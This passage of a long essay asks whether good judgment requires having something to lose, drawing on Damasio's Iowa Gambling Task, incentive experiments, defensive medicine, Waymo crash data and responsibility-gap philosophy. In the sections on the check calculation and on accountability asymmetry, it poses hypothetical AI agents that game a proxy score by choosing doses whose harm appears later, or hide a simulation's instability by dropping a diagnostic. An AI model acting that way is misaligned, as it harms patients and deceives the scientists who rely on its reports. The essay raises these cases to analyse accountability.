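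Shakeri also draws on the mathematics of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Such systems usually count a reward *t* steps away at γᵗ of its value, where γ is a number slightly below 1. Shakeri notes that engineers include γ to keep an infinite sum finite, not to model mortality, so the agent in effect has "infinite lives". But the same formula also describes a mortal agent. If an agent has a 1 − γ chance of ending at each step, its chance of surviving *t* steps is γᵗ. Its expected total reward, with no discounting, is then the sum of γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step *t*, which is the same as the discounted total. An agent with γ = 0.99 therefore chooses as if it had a 1 per cent chance of dying at every step and could expect to last about a hundred steps. So we cannot tell from the equation whether an agent's time is limited. Shakeri could reply that the ending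 must be real and must matter to the agent, but that is what Shakeri's argument was meant to prove.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, rely much less on death. They divide human judgment into seven stages and find that people and language models differ at each, in grounding, parsing, experience, motivation, causal reasoning, awareness of one's own uncertainty, and value. The differences in motivation and value bear most directly on stakes. Emotions and goals guide human judgment, whereas a model, they write, does not care about truth, outcomes or death. People also feel accountable because their errors affect their relationships, livelihoods and identities, while a model's errors have no "internal repercussions". But relationships, livelihoods and identities are social and economic stakes, and the paper treats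 the body mainly as a source of information, through sight, hearing and the sense of one's own posture.

Some of the other differences Quattrociocchi and his co-authors list look less secure. They describe a language model as taking a random walk through likely word sequences, with no model of the world behind it. That describes how the words are produced, but not what computes the probabilities. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) brings together research on the inner workings of these models and argues that the models develop structures that work like the kind of understanding that consists in seeing connections. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors also say that people can withhold judgment while a model must always predict. A model does have to produce a next word, but that word can begin a refusal or a request for more information.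 None of this shows that a model cares about anything, so the differences in motivation and value could remain even if the others turned out to be small.

The six positions compare as follows.

| | Does judgment need care? | Does care need a stake of one's own? | Must the stake be bodily? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haugeland | Yes, as does understanding a text | Yes, in who one is | No |
| Smith | Yes | It needs a self, but not clearly a stake | No |
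| Dreyfus | Yes, for human expertise | Yes, an emotional one | No, though relevance depends on the body |
| Jonas | Not part of his account of life | Yes | Yes |
| Shakeri | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Quattrociocchi and colleagues | Yes | Yes, mostly social and economic | No |

### Somatic markers and the Iowa Gambling Task

The neurologist Antonio Damasio offered evidence that bodily feelings help people decide. According to his *somatic marker hypothesis*, when someone considers an option, the brain brings back bodily feelings, such as a tightening stomach, that went with similar options in the past. These feelings mark some options as bad before any careful reasoning begins. Damasio thought this process depends on the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), he described a patient with damage there who, when asked to choose between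 two appointment dates, spent almost half an hour listing reasons for and against each.

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues tested the hypothesis in *Deciding Advantageously Before Knowing the Advantageous Strategy* (1997), using what psychologists now call the Iowa Gambling Task. Players started with $2,000 in play money and turned over cards from four decks. Two decks paid $100 a card, but occasional penalties totaled $1,250 for every ten cards, for a net loss of $250. The other two decks paid only $50 a card, but the penalties totaled $250 for every ten cards, for a net gain of $250. The researchers measured how much the players' skin sweated before each choice and periodically stopped the game to ask what they thought was going on.

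Ten healthy people and six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex took part. After a few losses, usually by about the tenth card, the healthy players began to sweat more before reaching for a bad deck. They also began to avoid the bad decks before they could say what was wrong with them. Seven of the ten eventually explained how the decks worked, and the other three chose well anyway. The patients showed no anticipatory sweating and kept choosing badly, even the three who had worked out which decks were bad.

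Maia and McClelland (2004) challenged the idea that players' bodies reacted to the bad decks before the players knew which decks were bad. They repeated the task with healthy players but asked much more specific questions, such as how good each deck was and how much players expected to win or lose from it. Players who chose well could nearly always report knowledge that justified their choices, and often they could identify the better decks before they chose them consistently. The sweating might therefore have resulted from what players already knew. In a 2005 reply, Bechara and colleagues pointed to the patients who knew which decks were bad and still chose them. But those patients may have had trouble unlearning an early preference for the bad decks, which pay well at first. When Fellows and Farah (2005) rearranged the cards so that the losses came early, patients with similar damage did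 as well as healthy people.

Even if Damasio was right about the mechanism, the experiment does not support the claim that good judgment requires a vulnerable body. The patients' bodies were as vulnerable as anyone else's, so vulnerability was not enough for good decisions. The money was not real, so the healthy players learned to choose well with almost nothing to lose. Real feedback from the body may not be essential either. North and O'Carroll (2001) found that people with spinal injuries in the neck, whose brains receive much less information from the body, performed normally on the task. Damasio had already allowed for this by proposing that the brain can simulate a bodily feeling without the body changing. This makes his hypothesis consistent with the finding, but it also implies that a simulation can sometimes replace the bodily change. He later took an interest in building machines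 with something like feelings.

Shakeri cites a remark by the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever about patients who deliberate endlessly because nothing matters to them, and treats it as evidence that care needs mortality. But the patient who could not choose a date was mortal. He lacked the feeling that the choice wasn't worth half an hour. The same lack had helped him when he drove to the hospital over icy roads. A driver ahead of him panicked, braked and skidded off, but he calmly steered across the same patch of ice.

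### Caring about what happens after one's death

People often care about things that will happen too late to affect them. They plant slow-growing trees, and parents worry about how their children will manage decades after the parents die. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asked readers to imagine that they will live a full life but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. Most people would find this horrifying, and he thought many would lose interest in projects such as cancer research, even though the collision would not shorten their own lives.

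A defender of the self claim can say that these concerns are really about oneself. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors list the wish to achieve a kind of symbolic immortality by leaving a lasting mark among the motives that shape human judgment. That wish may explain why a donor wants a name on a building, but it does not explain anonymous gifts very well. A defender could also follow Feinberg and count a lasting wish for someone else's good as a stake. But then anyone who cares deeply enough about an outcome has a stake in it, and the self claim adds nothing to the care claim.

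A better reply is that only a being with needs and fears of its own can learn to care about anything, although its concern may later extend to strangers and the distant future. Jonas's own ethics fits this pattern. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he asked people to protect human life long after their own deaths, and his model was a parent's care for a newborn. This version of the self claim may be true, and examples of people caring about the future do not refute it. But it only requires decision-makers to have had needs and fears of their own, so the decision itself may pose no risk to them. A drone operator who has known hunger and grief would meet this requirement as fully as a pilot in the cockpit. The claim would still exclude today's AI agents, but it would give no reason to prefer the judgment of people who are in danger.

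### Mathematics and open-ended work

Good performance may not require care at all. Mitchell lists gold medals in mathematics competitions among the achievements of reckoning, and AI systems have since proved major theorems that mathematicians had long failed to prove. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that serious thinking depends on having something to lose. Proving such theorems also takes more than following rules. Mathematicians have no rule for deciding which approach to a hard problem is promising, and they have to drop many ideas they aren't certain are wrong. If an AI system can do this without caring about the result, at least some of what people call good judgment in research does not require care.

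The usual reply is that mathematics is a special case because proofs can be checked, so a system can make thousands of bad guesses as long as it recognises the good one. Judgment is needed for decisions that can't be checked this way, such as choosing a blood thinner for a frail patient. If the patient does not bleed, nobody can tell whether a lower dose would have led to a stroke, and doctors may disagree about how to weigh the risk of bleeding against the risk of stroke.

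There is evidence that AI systems are weaker at this sort of work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the papers leading agents produced. Such research requires judging which questions are worth asking and whether a result is interesting, which is closer to Smith's judgment than finding a proof is.

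But the researchers do not attribute the gap to a lack of stakes. A simpler explanation is that developers can train a system on millions of problems whose answers a computer can check, while good feedback on a research paper is slow, expensive and sometimes wrong. If this explains most of the gap, better feedback should narrow it without giving the systems anything to lose. Kapoor and his co-authors expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and plan to repeat their tests as new models appear. Human researchers are also a poor example for the claim that good judgment requires a vulnerable body. They choose questions and decide which results are interesting, often very well, in offices where they usually face little physical danger.

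## Whether having something to lose improves decisions

The performance reading of the third premise is only that people decide better when they have something to lose. Taleb made the popular case for this in *Skin in the Game* (2018), which mainly criticizes people who keep the gains from a risk and leave the losses to others. One of his examples is Robert Rubin, a former US Treasury secretary, who received more than $120 million from Citibank in the decade before the 2008 financial crisis and paid nothing back when taxpayers rescued the bank.

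### Incentive and selection effects

Having something to lose could improve decisions in two ways. The prospect of a loss makes people more careful (the *incentive effect*), and losses remove people who decide badly, whether or not anyone becomes more careful (the *selection effect*). For example, a trader who goes bankrupt can't make another bad trade. Taleb thinks transport became safer partly through selection, because many of the most dangerous drivers and pilots have died.

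*Large Stakes and Big Mistakes*, by Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues, cites a study by the economist Edward Lazear that shows both effects. When a company that installed car windscreens switched from hourly wages to payment per job, its productivity rose by 44 per cent. Lazear attributed about half of the gain to the same workers producing more. Much of the rest seems to have come from changes in the workforce, because fast workers now had more reason to join and stay.

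Selection does not require the decider to have anything at stake. If a hospital withdraws an AI agent that often gets doses wrong, later patients are safer even if the agent loses nothing. Selection may work better on software, since engineers can correct a fault in every copy, whereas dismissing one careless nurse does nothing about the others. But every copy also shares the faults nobody has found yet. The case for preferring human judgment therefore has to rest mainly on the incentive effect.

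### What a check is worth

The incentive effect depends on how much of the loss the decider would bear. Suppose a check costs 50 and cuts the chance of a 10,000 loss from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The expected loss falls from 200 to 100, so the check is worth doing. A decider who pays for the check and would bear the whole loss has good reason to do it, but one who would bear only a fifth of the loss skips it, because spending 50 would reduce their own expected loss by only 20.

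A decision-maker who bears a share *s* of a loss *L* gains by paying *c* for a check that lowers the probability of the loss from *p* to *q* only if *s*(*p* − *q*)*L* > *c*. If the check costs 50 and reduces the expected loss by 100, *s* must be more than one half. An AI agent that bears none of the loss would skip the check if it considered only its own losses. But it would do the check if its objective counted the whole loss, because the expected reduction of 100 exceeds the cost of 50.

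Selection works poorly when losses are this rare. Over fifty decisions, someone who always skips the check has a 64 per cent chance of at least one loss, compared with 40 per cent for someone who always does it. An employer who dismissed everyone who had a loss would dismiss many careful people and keep more than a third of the careless ones.

Having something to lose is one way to make a decision-maker consider harm, but there are others. A nurse who cares about a patient considers the harm a bleed would do, even though the patient would be the one to suffer it. An AI agent's objective can also include that harm, but including it does not guarantee that it will affect what the agent does.

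Sometimes the objective leaves out the harm, as it did for DeBardeleben's simulation agent. It can also count a poor substitute. If a hospital scores its agent on bleeds that staff report before discharge, the agent can improve its score by choosing doses whose damage appears a week later, at home. Training may also fail to give a system the aim its developers wrote down, so the agent in the calculation might skip the check even though its written objective counts the whole loss.

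One advantage of having a stake in a decision is that nobody has to list the possible harms in advance. A pilot has reason to avoid every kind of fatal crash, including kinds that no manual describes. But a stake only gives people reason to avoid harms that fall on them. If the person deciding bears a fifth of the loss, their stake leaves out most of the harm, much as an AI agent's badly written objective does.

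### Experiments with high pay

The calculation assumes that someone who wants to avoid a loss knows how to do so. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested what happens when people have a strong reason to get an answer right but may not know how. In 2019 they gave 1,236 students in Nairobi questions that people often get wrong. Each student answered two questions without a bonus, then two on a different kind of problem. One of the second pair was chosen at random, and the student earned a bonus if that answer was right. The bonus was about $1.30 in some sessions and about $130, more than the median student's monthly income, in others.

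One question concerned breast cancer screening, where 1 per cent of the women screened have cancer. The test is positive for 80 per cent of those who have it and 9.6 per cent of those who do not. A woman with a positive result therefore has about a 7.8 per cent chance of having cancer. Most people greatly overestimate this chance because they overlook how many healthy women are screened, and so how many false positives there are.

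The larger bonus made students spend about 40 per cent longer on each question, but their answers barely improved. On the abstract versions of problems like the screening question, they got about 11 per cent right with the small bonus and 8 per cent with the large one, a difference that could easily be chance. They clearly improved only on questions with a tempting wrong answer, such as what a ball costs if a bat and ball cost 110 shillings together and the bat costs 100 more than the ball (the answer is 5 shillings, not 10). Correct answers to these questions rose from 38 to about 48 per cent. Even with a month's income at stake, students got between 40 and 90 per cent of answers wrong, depending on the task.

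These results surprised specialists, as the 68 researchers who forecast them had expected performance to improve by about 25 per cent when the bonus went from small to large. Enke and colleagues suggest that extra effort helps people distrust a hasty first answer but doesn't give them a method they lack. By the same reasoning, fear of losing a licence might make a nurse read the order twice, but it wouldn't help one who doesn't know how two drugs interact.

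The experiment is limited evidence about work. The students had one sitting and could not train or ask a colleague, whereas someone with a lasting stake can do both. The students also stood to gain a bonus rather than lose something they already had, and people may react differently to a loss.

Very high pay can make performance worse. In late 2002, Ariely and his co-authors had 87 residents of a rural town in India play six games that tested memory, creativity and motor skill. The top prize for each game was 4, 40 or 400 rupees, depending on the group, and 400 rupees was close to what an average person in rural India spent in a month. Players reached the "very good" level in 25.6 per cent of games at low pay, 22.2 per cent at medium pay and 6.3 per cent at high pay. In one game, a quarter of the low-pay players fitted nine metal quarter-circles into a frame within two minutes, but none of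 the high-pay players did.

The researchers then tested 24 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on two tasks, each with maximum payments of $30 and $300. The higher payment made them better at alternately pressing two keys but worse at finding pairs of numbers that added up to ten. An audience also worsened performance in Chicago, where students solved an average of 1.16 anagrams out of three in private but only 0.67 in front of the group.

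Ariely and colleagues explain the results partly by "choking under pressure", in which people pay too much attention to a skill they normally perform without thinking, or become too anxious to concentrate. The samples were small and most of the tasks were games, so the exact figures may not carry over to other work. But a threat to someone's body would probably cause at least as much anxiety as a large bonus, so we might expect a surgeon to operate worse under threat of injury.

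### When accountability helps

At work, people have to explain their decisions more often than they take tests for money. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed experiments on people who expect to justify their judgments to others. They concluded that this expectation can reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. It is most likely to make people think harder and criticise their own reasoning if they learn before forming an opinion that they will have to explain themselves, and if they don't know what the audience already thinks. It also helps if the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, wants an accurate answer and cares how they reached it.

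These conditions make sense given how people try to avoid criticism. Someone who knows the boss's opinion can just agree with it, and someone who has already taken a position tends to defend it. For someone who doesn't know the boss's opinion and hasn't taken a position, the safest course is to look for objections before anyone else raises them. Even then, more thought is not always better. In some experiments, accountable people gave more weight to irrelevant details about a person, apparently because they tried to use everything they had been told.

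Organisations therefore have to decide what kind of accountability they want. An intelligence agency, for example, can judge its analysts by how they reached their conclusions or by whether those conclusions proved right, and their superiors can tolerate dissent or punish it (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011, *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*). In an interview published by GovExec (2017), Tetlock said that only specialised, carefully crafted forms of accountability make people more self-critical.

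The nurse in the hospital case has the wrong kind of stake. If the ward manager is known to want quick approvals, the nurse has a reason to approve. A disciplinary hearing after the patient bleeds comes too late to improve that decision, although the prospect of one might improve others. The hospital could instead review a random sample of approvals each week and ask the nurse to explain them, whether or not anyone was harmed. That would probably improve the nurse's judgment more than a harsher penalty would.

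### Doctors whose patients cannot sue

The calculation about the check also predicts the opposite mistake, ordering a check that costs more than it saves. If someone else pays, a decider who bears a fifth of the loss gains 20 by ordering the check, even if it costs 500 and wastes 400 overall. Doctors are often in this position, since patients and insurers pay for tests while doctors worry about lawsuits, and critics call the resulting overtesting defensive medicine.

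Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, studied how common the practice is by using a peculiarity of American military health care. Active-duty patients can sue for malpractice if they are treated at a civilian hospital, but not if they are treated on base. Their dependents can sue in either place. According to NBER's summary of the research, *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), the economists used records of nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013. They compared active-duty patients treated on and off base, and used the patients who could always sue to adjust for other differences between the two kinds of hospital. They also studied closures of base hospitals, which moved many active-duty patients to places where they could sue.

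Both methods gave about the same result. When patients could not sue, spending on hospital inpatients was about 5 per cent lower and doctors did 22 per cent less diagnostic testing. Frakes and Gruber found no measurable harm to patients on measures including deaths and readmissions. They call the evidence "suggestive", and it comes from unusually healthy patients and from doctors who are more likely than most to be salaried.

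*Association of physician malpractice claims rates with admissions for low-risk chest pain* provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Between 2008 and 2017, emergency departments admitted more patients with low-risk chest pain in states and years with more malpractice claims. But admission and claim rates both fell over the decade, and something else may have lowered them.

These doctors did respond to having something at stake, but they seem to have done so by trying to avoid lawsuits, which doesn't always help patients. Lawsuits may have other merits, such as compensating injured people. But if the military results are typical, an AI agent that ordered tests by comparing their cost with their benefit to the patient could make better decisions than a doctor who feared being sued.

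### Why judges must step aside

Courts treat some stakes as a reason to take a decision away from someone. US federal judges must withdraw, or *recuse* themselves, from cases involving a company in which they own even one share. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the US Supreme Court overturned a conviction by a mayor who tried people for alcohol offences and received a fee only when he convicted them. He had earned $12 from convicting Tumey. The Court ruled that nobody should face a judge who profits from a guilty verdict.

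The fee gave the mayor a stake in the verdict. It may well have made him work harder, but it also gave him a reason to convict whether or not the defendant was guilty. A stake can make someone put more effort into a decision and also bias them towards one answer, and a larger stake can increase both effects. For example, a judge who owns shares in a defendant company may read the whole file closely but look for reasons to rule in the company's favour.

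A defender of the argument from stakes can reply that these are the wrong stakes. A pilot and the passengers all want to land safely, so the pilot's stake favours the right decision. This reply is fair, but it changes the premise from having something to lose to having something to lose by deciding badly. A judge's reputation comes closer to meeting this condition than the mayor's fee did, since other judges and lawyers will read a poor ruling.

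The law also protects judges from many of the consequences of honest mistakes. US federal judges keep their posts during good behaviour, Congress cannot cut their pay, and people who lose a case cannot sue the judge for damages over the ruling. The usual argument for this immunity is that a judge who feared lawsuits would favour whoever was most likely to sue. These protections are hard to reconcile with the idea that stakes generally improve judgment. Judges remain answerable in other ways, since they usually publish their reasons and a higher court can reverse them.

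### Driving with and without a body at risk

Driving is a good test of the performance reading because people who drive badly may die in a crash, which gives them a bodily stake that mostly favours safe driving. The software that drives a driverless car has no such stake, though any passengers do.

It is unclear how much the risk of injury affects people's driving. The economist Gordon Tullock suggested that a spike on the steering wheel, pointing at the driver's chest, would make people drive more carefully. By the same reasoning, seat belts should make them less careful. Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American safety rules had saved people inside cars but led to more pedestrian deaths, because better-protected drivers took more risks. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) later studied seat belt laws across US states and found no significant evidence of this effect. But a driver wearing a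 belt still has a lot to lose, so their result does not show that a driver with no body at risk would be as careful.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, says its cars were involved in 841 fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have been over the same distance, a fall of 82 per cent, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). These figures imply about 185 injury crashes, against roughly 1,025 for human drivers. The comparison covers 271 million driverless miles, and Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, notes that the difference was larger still for crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists, in which a human driver's own body is least at risk.

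Waymo produced these figures itself, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent research group funded by insurers, also found fewer crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the institute's result as 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for people, over about 50 million miles. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) suggests that Austin was an exception. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that data on driverless crashes are much harder to sort through than data on human ones. That is a reason to doubt the exact percentages, but only very large errors would remove the whole difference. Waymo's mileage is too low for a reliable comparison of deaths. American drivers average a little over one death per 100 million miles,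 so we would expect only about three over Waymo's mileage.

The crash figures also miss some kinds of bad driving. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard". *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that several had entered a construction closure and that one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and no car had crashed, but it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one for a problem it could not yet fix (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, November 2026).

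Most human drivers would have stayed behind the patrol cars, partly for fear of arrest and partly because they would understand why the police were there. We can't tell from the incident which of these the software lacked. Drivers rarely encounter road closures like this one, and better training on them might solve the problem without giving the software anything to lose.

Even with these failures, the record is strong evidence against the version of the performance reading in which a driver needs a body at risk to avoid crashes. People have bodies at risk and still drive less safely than the software. But the record doesn't show that stakes are useless to people, because Waymo's cars differ from human drivers in many other ways, such as seeing in every direction at once and never driving drunk or tired. Fear may well make people safer drivers, even if they still crash more often than Waymo's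 cars.

A defender can also point out that Waymo could lose money, customers or its permission to operate if one of its cars injures someone, so its engineers have strong reasons to make the software take harm to others into account. This may be an important part of why the cars are safe. But those people bear the consequences of how they design and supervise the system, and nobody at risk in the crash has to decide when the car brakes. The defender would have shown that stakes somewhere in an organisation are useful, but not that a person should make each decision.

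The comparison is much weaker evidence about open-ended judgment. Crashes, like errors in a proof, are easy to recognise, and a fleet drives enough miles for engineers to learn from them. Doctors choosing a blood thinner for a frail patient have no agreed measure of success. An AI agent might still choose better than a doctor who could lose their licence, but someone would first have to decide what counts as a better choice, which driving data can't settle.

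## Whether an AI agent can be held responsible

On the answerability reading of the third premise, stakes matter because they make the decider someone we can properly ask to justify the decision. An AI agent seems the wrong sort of thing to ask, and a driverless car's safety record has little bearing on this reading.

"Responsible" can mean several things. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) gives the example of a scientist who stumbles when a fly gets into her eye and drops a tube of poison, killing her colleagues. She caused the deaths, but we would not blame her as we would a terrorist who dropped the tube on purpose. In the hospital case, the agent, the nurse and the hospital all helped cause the bleed, but they differ in whether they owe anyone an explanation, face sanctions or have to pay. *Liability*, the legal duty to pay for or repair harm, can exist without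 blame.

| | AI agent | Nurse | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused the harm | Yes, by proposing the dose | Yes, by approving it | Yes, by using the agent |
| Answerability | No | Yes, for the approval | Yes, for choosing and supervising the agent |
| Accountability | No | Yes, through discipline or loss of a licence | Yes, through regulators |
| Liability | No | Possibly | Yes, it pays compensation |

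When one person acts alone, these kinds of responsibility usually go together. A drunk driver who hits a pedestrian causes the injury, deserves the blame, and may have to pay damages and go to prison. In the hospital case, the agent chose the dose but has none of the other three kinds of responsibility. Philosophers disagree about whether this leaves some responsibility that no one bears, or whether the nurse and the hospital can bear all of it.

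### The responsibility gap

A *responsibility gap* is a harm for which no one seems to meet the conditions for being held responsible. The term comes from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which starts from the principle that it is fair to hold people responsible only for what they control. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operating instructions determine who has control. Someone who burns down a house by using a candle normally is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible.

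Machines that learn make it harder to hold either the operator or the programmer responsible. Matthias imagined a Mars vehicle that records images of the ground it crosses and how difficult each stretch was, then uses these records to choose its route. The vehicle drives into a hole, though the operator never commanded it to. The programmer can reply that the program worked correctly and that the choice of route depended on what the vehicle had learned on Mars. Nobody could simply have looked up what it had learned, because a neural network stores this as numbers that people cannot read as rules. A machine that learns by trial and error also has to make some errors. Matthias concluded that, for a growing class of machine actions, nobody has enough control to be responsible.

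Matthias's example closest to the hospital case is a program that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer but accepted more false alarms, which can cause patients great distress and expense. If an expert checked every diagnosis, patients would have someone to hold responsible, but the program is meant for places without an expert. A nurse can check the hospital's agent, though perhaps not well. The agent probably does not learn on the ward, since developers usually fix a language model's weights before releasing it. Matthias's point about learning on the job therefore applies less to the agent, though his point about unreadable networks still applies.

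Matthias's argument is weak where it infers that makers aren't responsible for a particular act because they couldn't control it. He considered the reply that makers can predict a learning machine's errors statistically, but rejected it because a statistic doesn't guarantee that no error will happen. Yet people are often held responsible for risks even when they couldn't have known who would be harmed. We blame a haulage firm that sends out lorries with worn brakes, even though it can't tell which one will crash. Similarly, a hospital that knows one in a thousand of an agent's proposed doses is dangerous can decide whether to use the agent, for which patients and with what checks. If it decides carefully and a patient still bleeds, perhaps nobody is at fault. But medicine had blameless accidents long before AI, and Matthias noted that society shares the cost of such accidents through taxes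 and insurance.

### Sparrow on punishment and suffering

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who is responsible and what that person's reasons were.

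Sparrow argues that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. The programmers may have warned the buyers about the weapon's limits, and the more it learns for itself, the more blaming them is like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer would be responsible if the weapon were merely inaccurate, like long-range artillery. But if it really chooses its own targets, Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to punish the officer for a choice the officer did not control.

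Sparrow argues that to hold the machine itself morally responsible is to treat it as a proper target of blame, and therefore of punishment. Punishment has to make its target suffer, and it is hard to imagine a machine suffering. People could dock a robot's wages, lock it up, damage it or destroy it, and this might satisfy their wish for revenge. But it would count as punishment only if the robot's suffering had the same moral weight as a person's. We would have to feel that we had seriously wronged the robot if it turned out to be innocent. Such a robot would be a *moral patient*, a being whose interests matter morally for its own sake. Sending it to war to spare soldiers would then defeat the purpose, because the robot would be a soldier whose suffering mattered as much as a person's.

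On Sparrow's argument, an agent can be responsible only if it can lose something. The loss need not be bodily, since remorse and loneliness are also forms of suffering. But the capacity to suffer is not enough for responsibility. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* points out that a dog can feel pain, but we do not hold it responsible for knocking over a vase with its tail. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who suffer and make choices but do not fully understand the moral side of what they do. An AI agent that could suffer might also lack that understanding.

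The officer's innocence is also doubtful. Someone who orders a murder shares responsibility for it with the killer, even though the killer chose to obey. Sparrow's officer did not order a massacre but did release a weapon that might commit one, and a court could punish that as recklessness even though the officer did not pick the target. Sparrow also accepted that the weapons of his day were still like artillery, so his argument concerns much more independent machines.

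### The retribution gap

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), the legal scholar John Danaher argues that it is easier to compensate victims than to satisfy people who want to see a wrongdoer punished. The law could make manufacturers pay whether or not they were at fault, or set up a fund for victims.

1. When an agent causes a moral harm, people look for someone who deserves punishment, either that agent or whoever is responsible for it.
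2. As people use more robots, robots will cause more such harms.
3. People will therefore want to punish robots, or their makers and programmers.
4. Neither the robots nor these people will deserve it.
5. If people want to punish someone and nobody deserves it, there is a retribution gap.
6. The spread of robots will therefore create a retribution gap.

In support of the first premise, Danaher cites experiments in which people punish those who break a group's norms, even when doing so leaves the punishers worse off. People also base the amount of punishment more on how blameworthy the offender is than on whether the punishment will prevent anything. The second premise is hard to dispute, because even robots that are safer than people will cause some harm if there are enough of them.

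The argument depends heavily on its fourth premise. Danaher doubts that robots have the intentions and moral understanding that blame requires. Their makers may have both, but they do not intend or recklessly risk a harm they could not foresee, and any remaining blame is divided among a large team, leaving little for each member. A manufacturer that hid a known fault would still deserve blame, since Danaher claims only that blame will become harder to justify as robots act more independently.

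Someone who believes strictly in giving people what they deserve can object to the fifth premise. If nobody deserves punishment, nothing is missing when nobody is punished. Danaher accepts this but worries about what frustrated people will do, such as punishing a scapegoat. In the hospital case, the nurse would be an obvious target. He also considers whether people might be content to punish the machine, as Basil Fawlty does in the sitcom *Fawlty Towers* when he thrashes his broken-down car with a branch. He replies that they would be fooling themselves, and that companies would have a reason to build humanlike robots that draw blame away from the company.

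The retribution gap gives little support to the argument from stakes. If a hospital put a nurse in charge of the doses an agent sets just to have someone to punish, it would be creating the scapegoat Danaher fears. He has since argued in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some responsibility gaps are welcome.

### Denying the gap, or censuring without blame

Other philosophers deny that AI creates a responsibility gap. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, opposes both the pessimists who want to halt the technology and the optimists who want to bridge the gap. He regards moral responsibility as a flexible practice that can include new kinds of machine. Kiener (2025) argues that harms caused by AI involve an abundance of responsibility, because many people are responsible for each one.

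When many people share responsibility for a harm and their shares are hard to separate, it can look as if nobody is responsible. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. The crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep, nobody had checked them, and the designers had not fitted a light to warn the captain that they were open. Several people were responsible, although investigators had to work out who was responsible for what.

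Calling an agent autonomous can hide this kind of shared responsibility. Medsker and Virmani (2026) point out in *The accountability vacuum* that engineers call a system autonomous if it works without a prompt at each step, while philosophers who follow Kant call a being autonomous if it gives itself moral law. If an agent deletes a company's live systems, saying that it acted autonomously draws attention away from the people who set its permissions, trained it and put it to work. Matthias has also come to look for responsibility among the powerful, telling The Irish Times in 2023 that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

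In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued that an artificial agent can be a source of good or evil without being morally responsible for it. They compared such agents to search-and-rescue dogs, which do good but aren't morally responsible for it. They held that people can censure a harmful agent by modifying it, disconnecting it or deleting it without a backup. This avoids Sparrow's problem, because this kind of censure does not require the agent to suffer. But it does not make the agent answerable to anyone, and calling these measures "censure" adds little to a description of them.

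### What accountability asymmetry means

DeBardeleben sets aside blame and asks what prevents a bad action. Alignment, accountability and liability act on different things, so the answer has several parts. For example, suppose the simulation agent has to rescue a run that failed because the simulated physics is unstable, and the only early sign is a diagnostic showing drift in a quantity that should stay constant. The agent could add artificial damping, loosen the error tolerance or drop the diagnostic. Any of these might let the run finish while hiding the instability, which is what the scientists most need to know about.

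*Alignment* means shaping a model to behave as people intend. It can make the agent less likely to drop the diagnostic, but it gives the agent nothing to lose by doing so. Accountability applies to a person, such as a scientist who could lose access or a job for taking the same shortcut. Liability applies to an organisation. A laboratory that has to pay for the consequences has good reason to choose and supervise its agents carefully, but the agent does not share its losses.

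An agent can therefore be well aligned but not accountable, and a firm's liability may not deter its agent. DeBardeleben also cites Anthropic's release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Anthropic reported little misaligned behaviour but still restricted access to Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, because its hacking abilities could cause damage. This only partly supports the claim that alignment is not enough, since a well-aligned model can still be dangerous if people misuse it.

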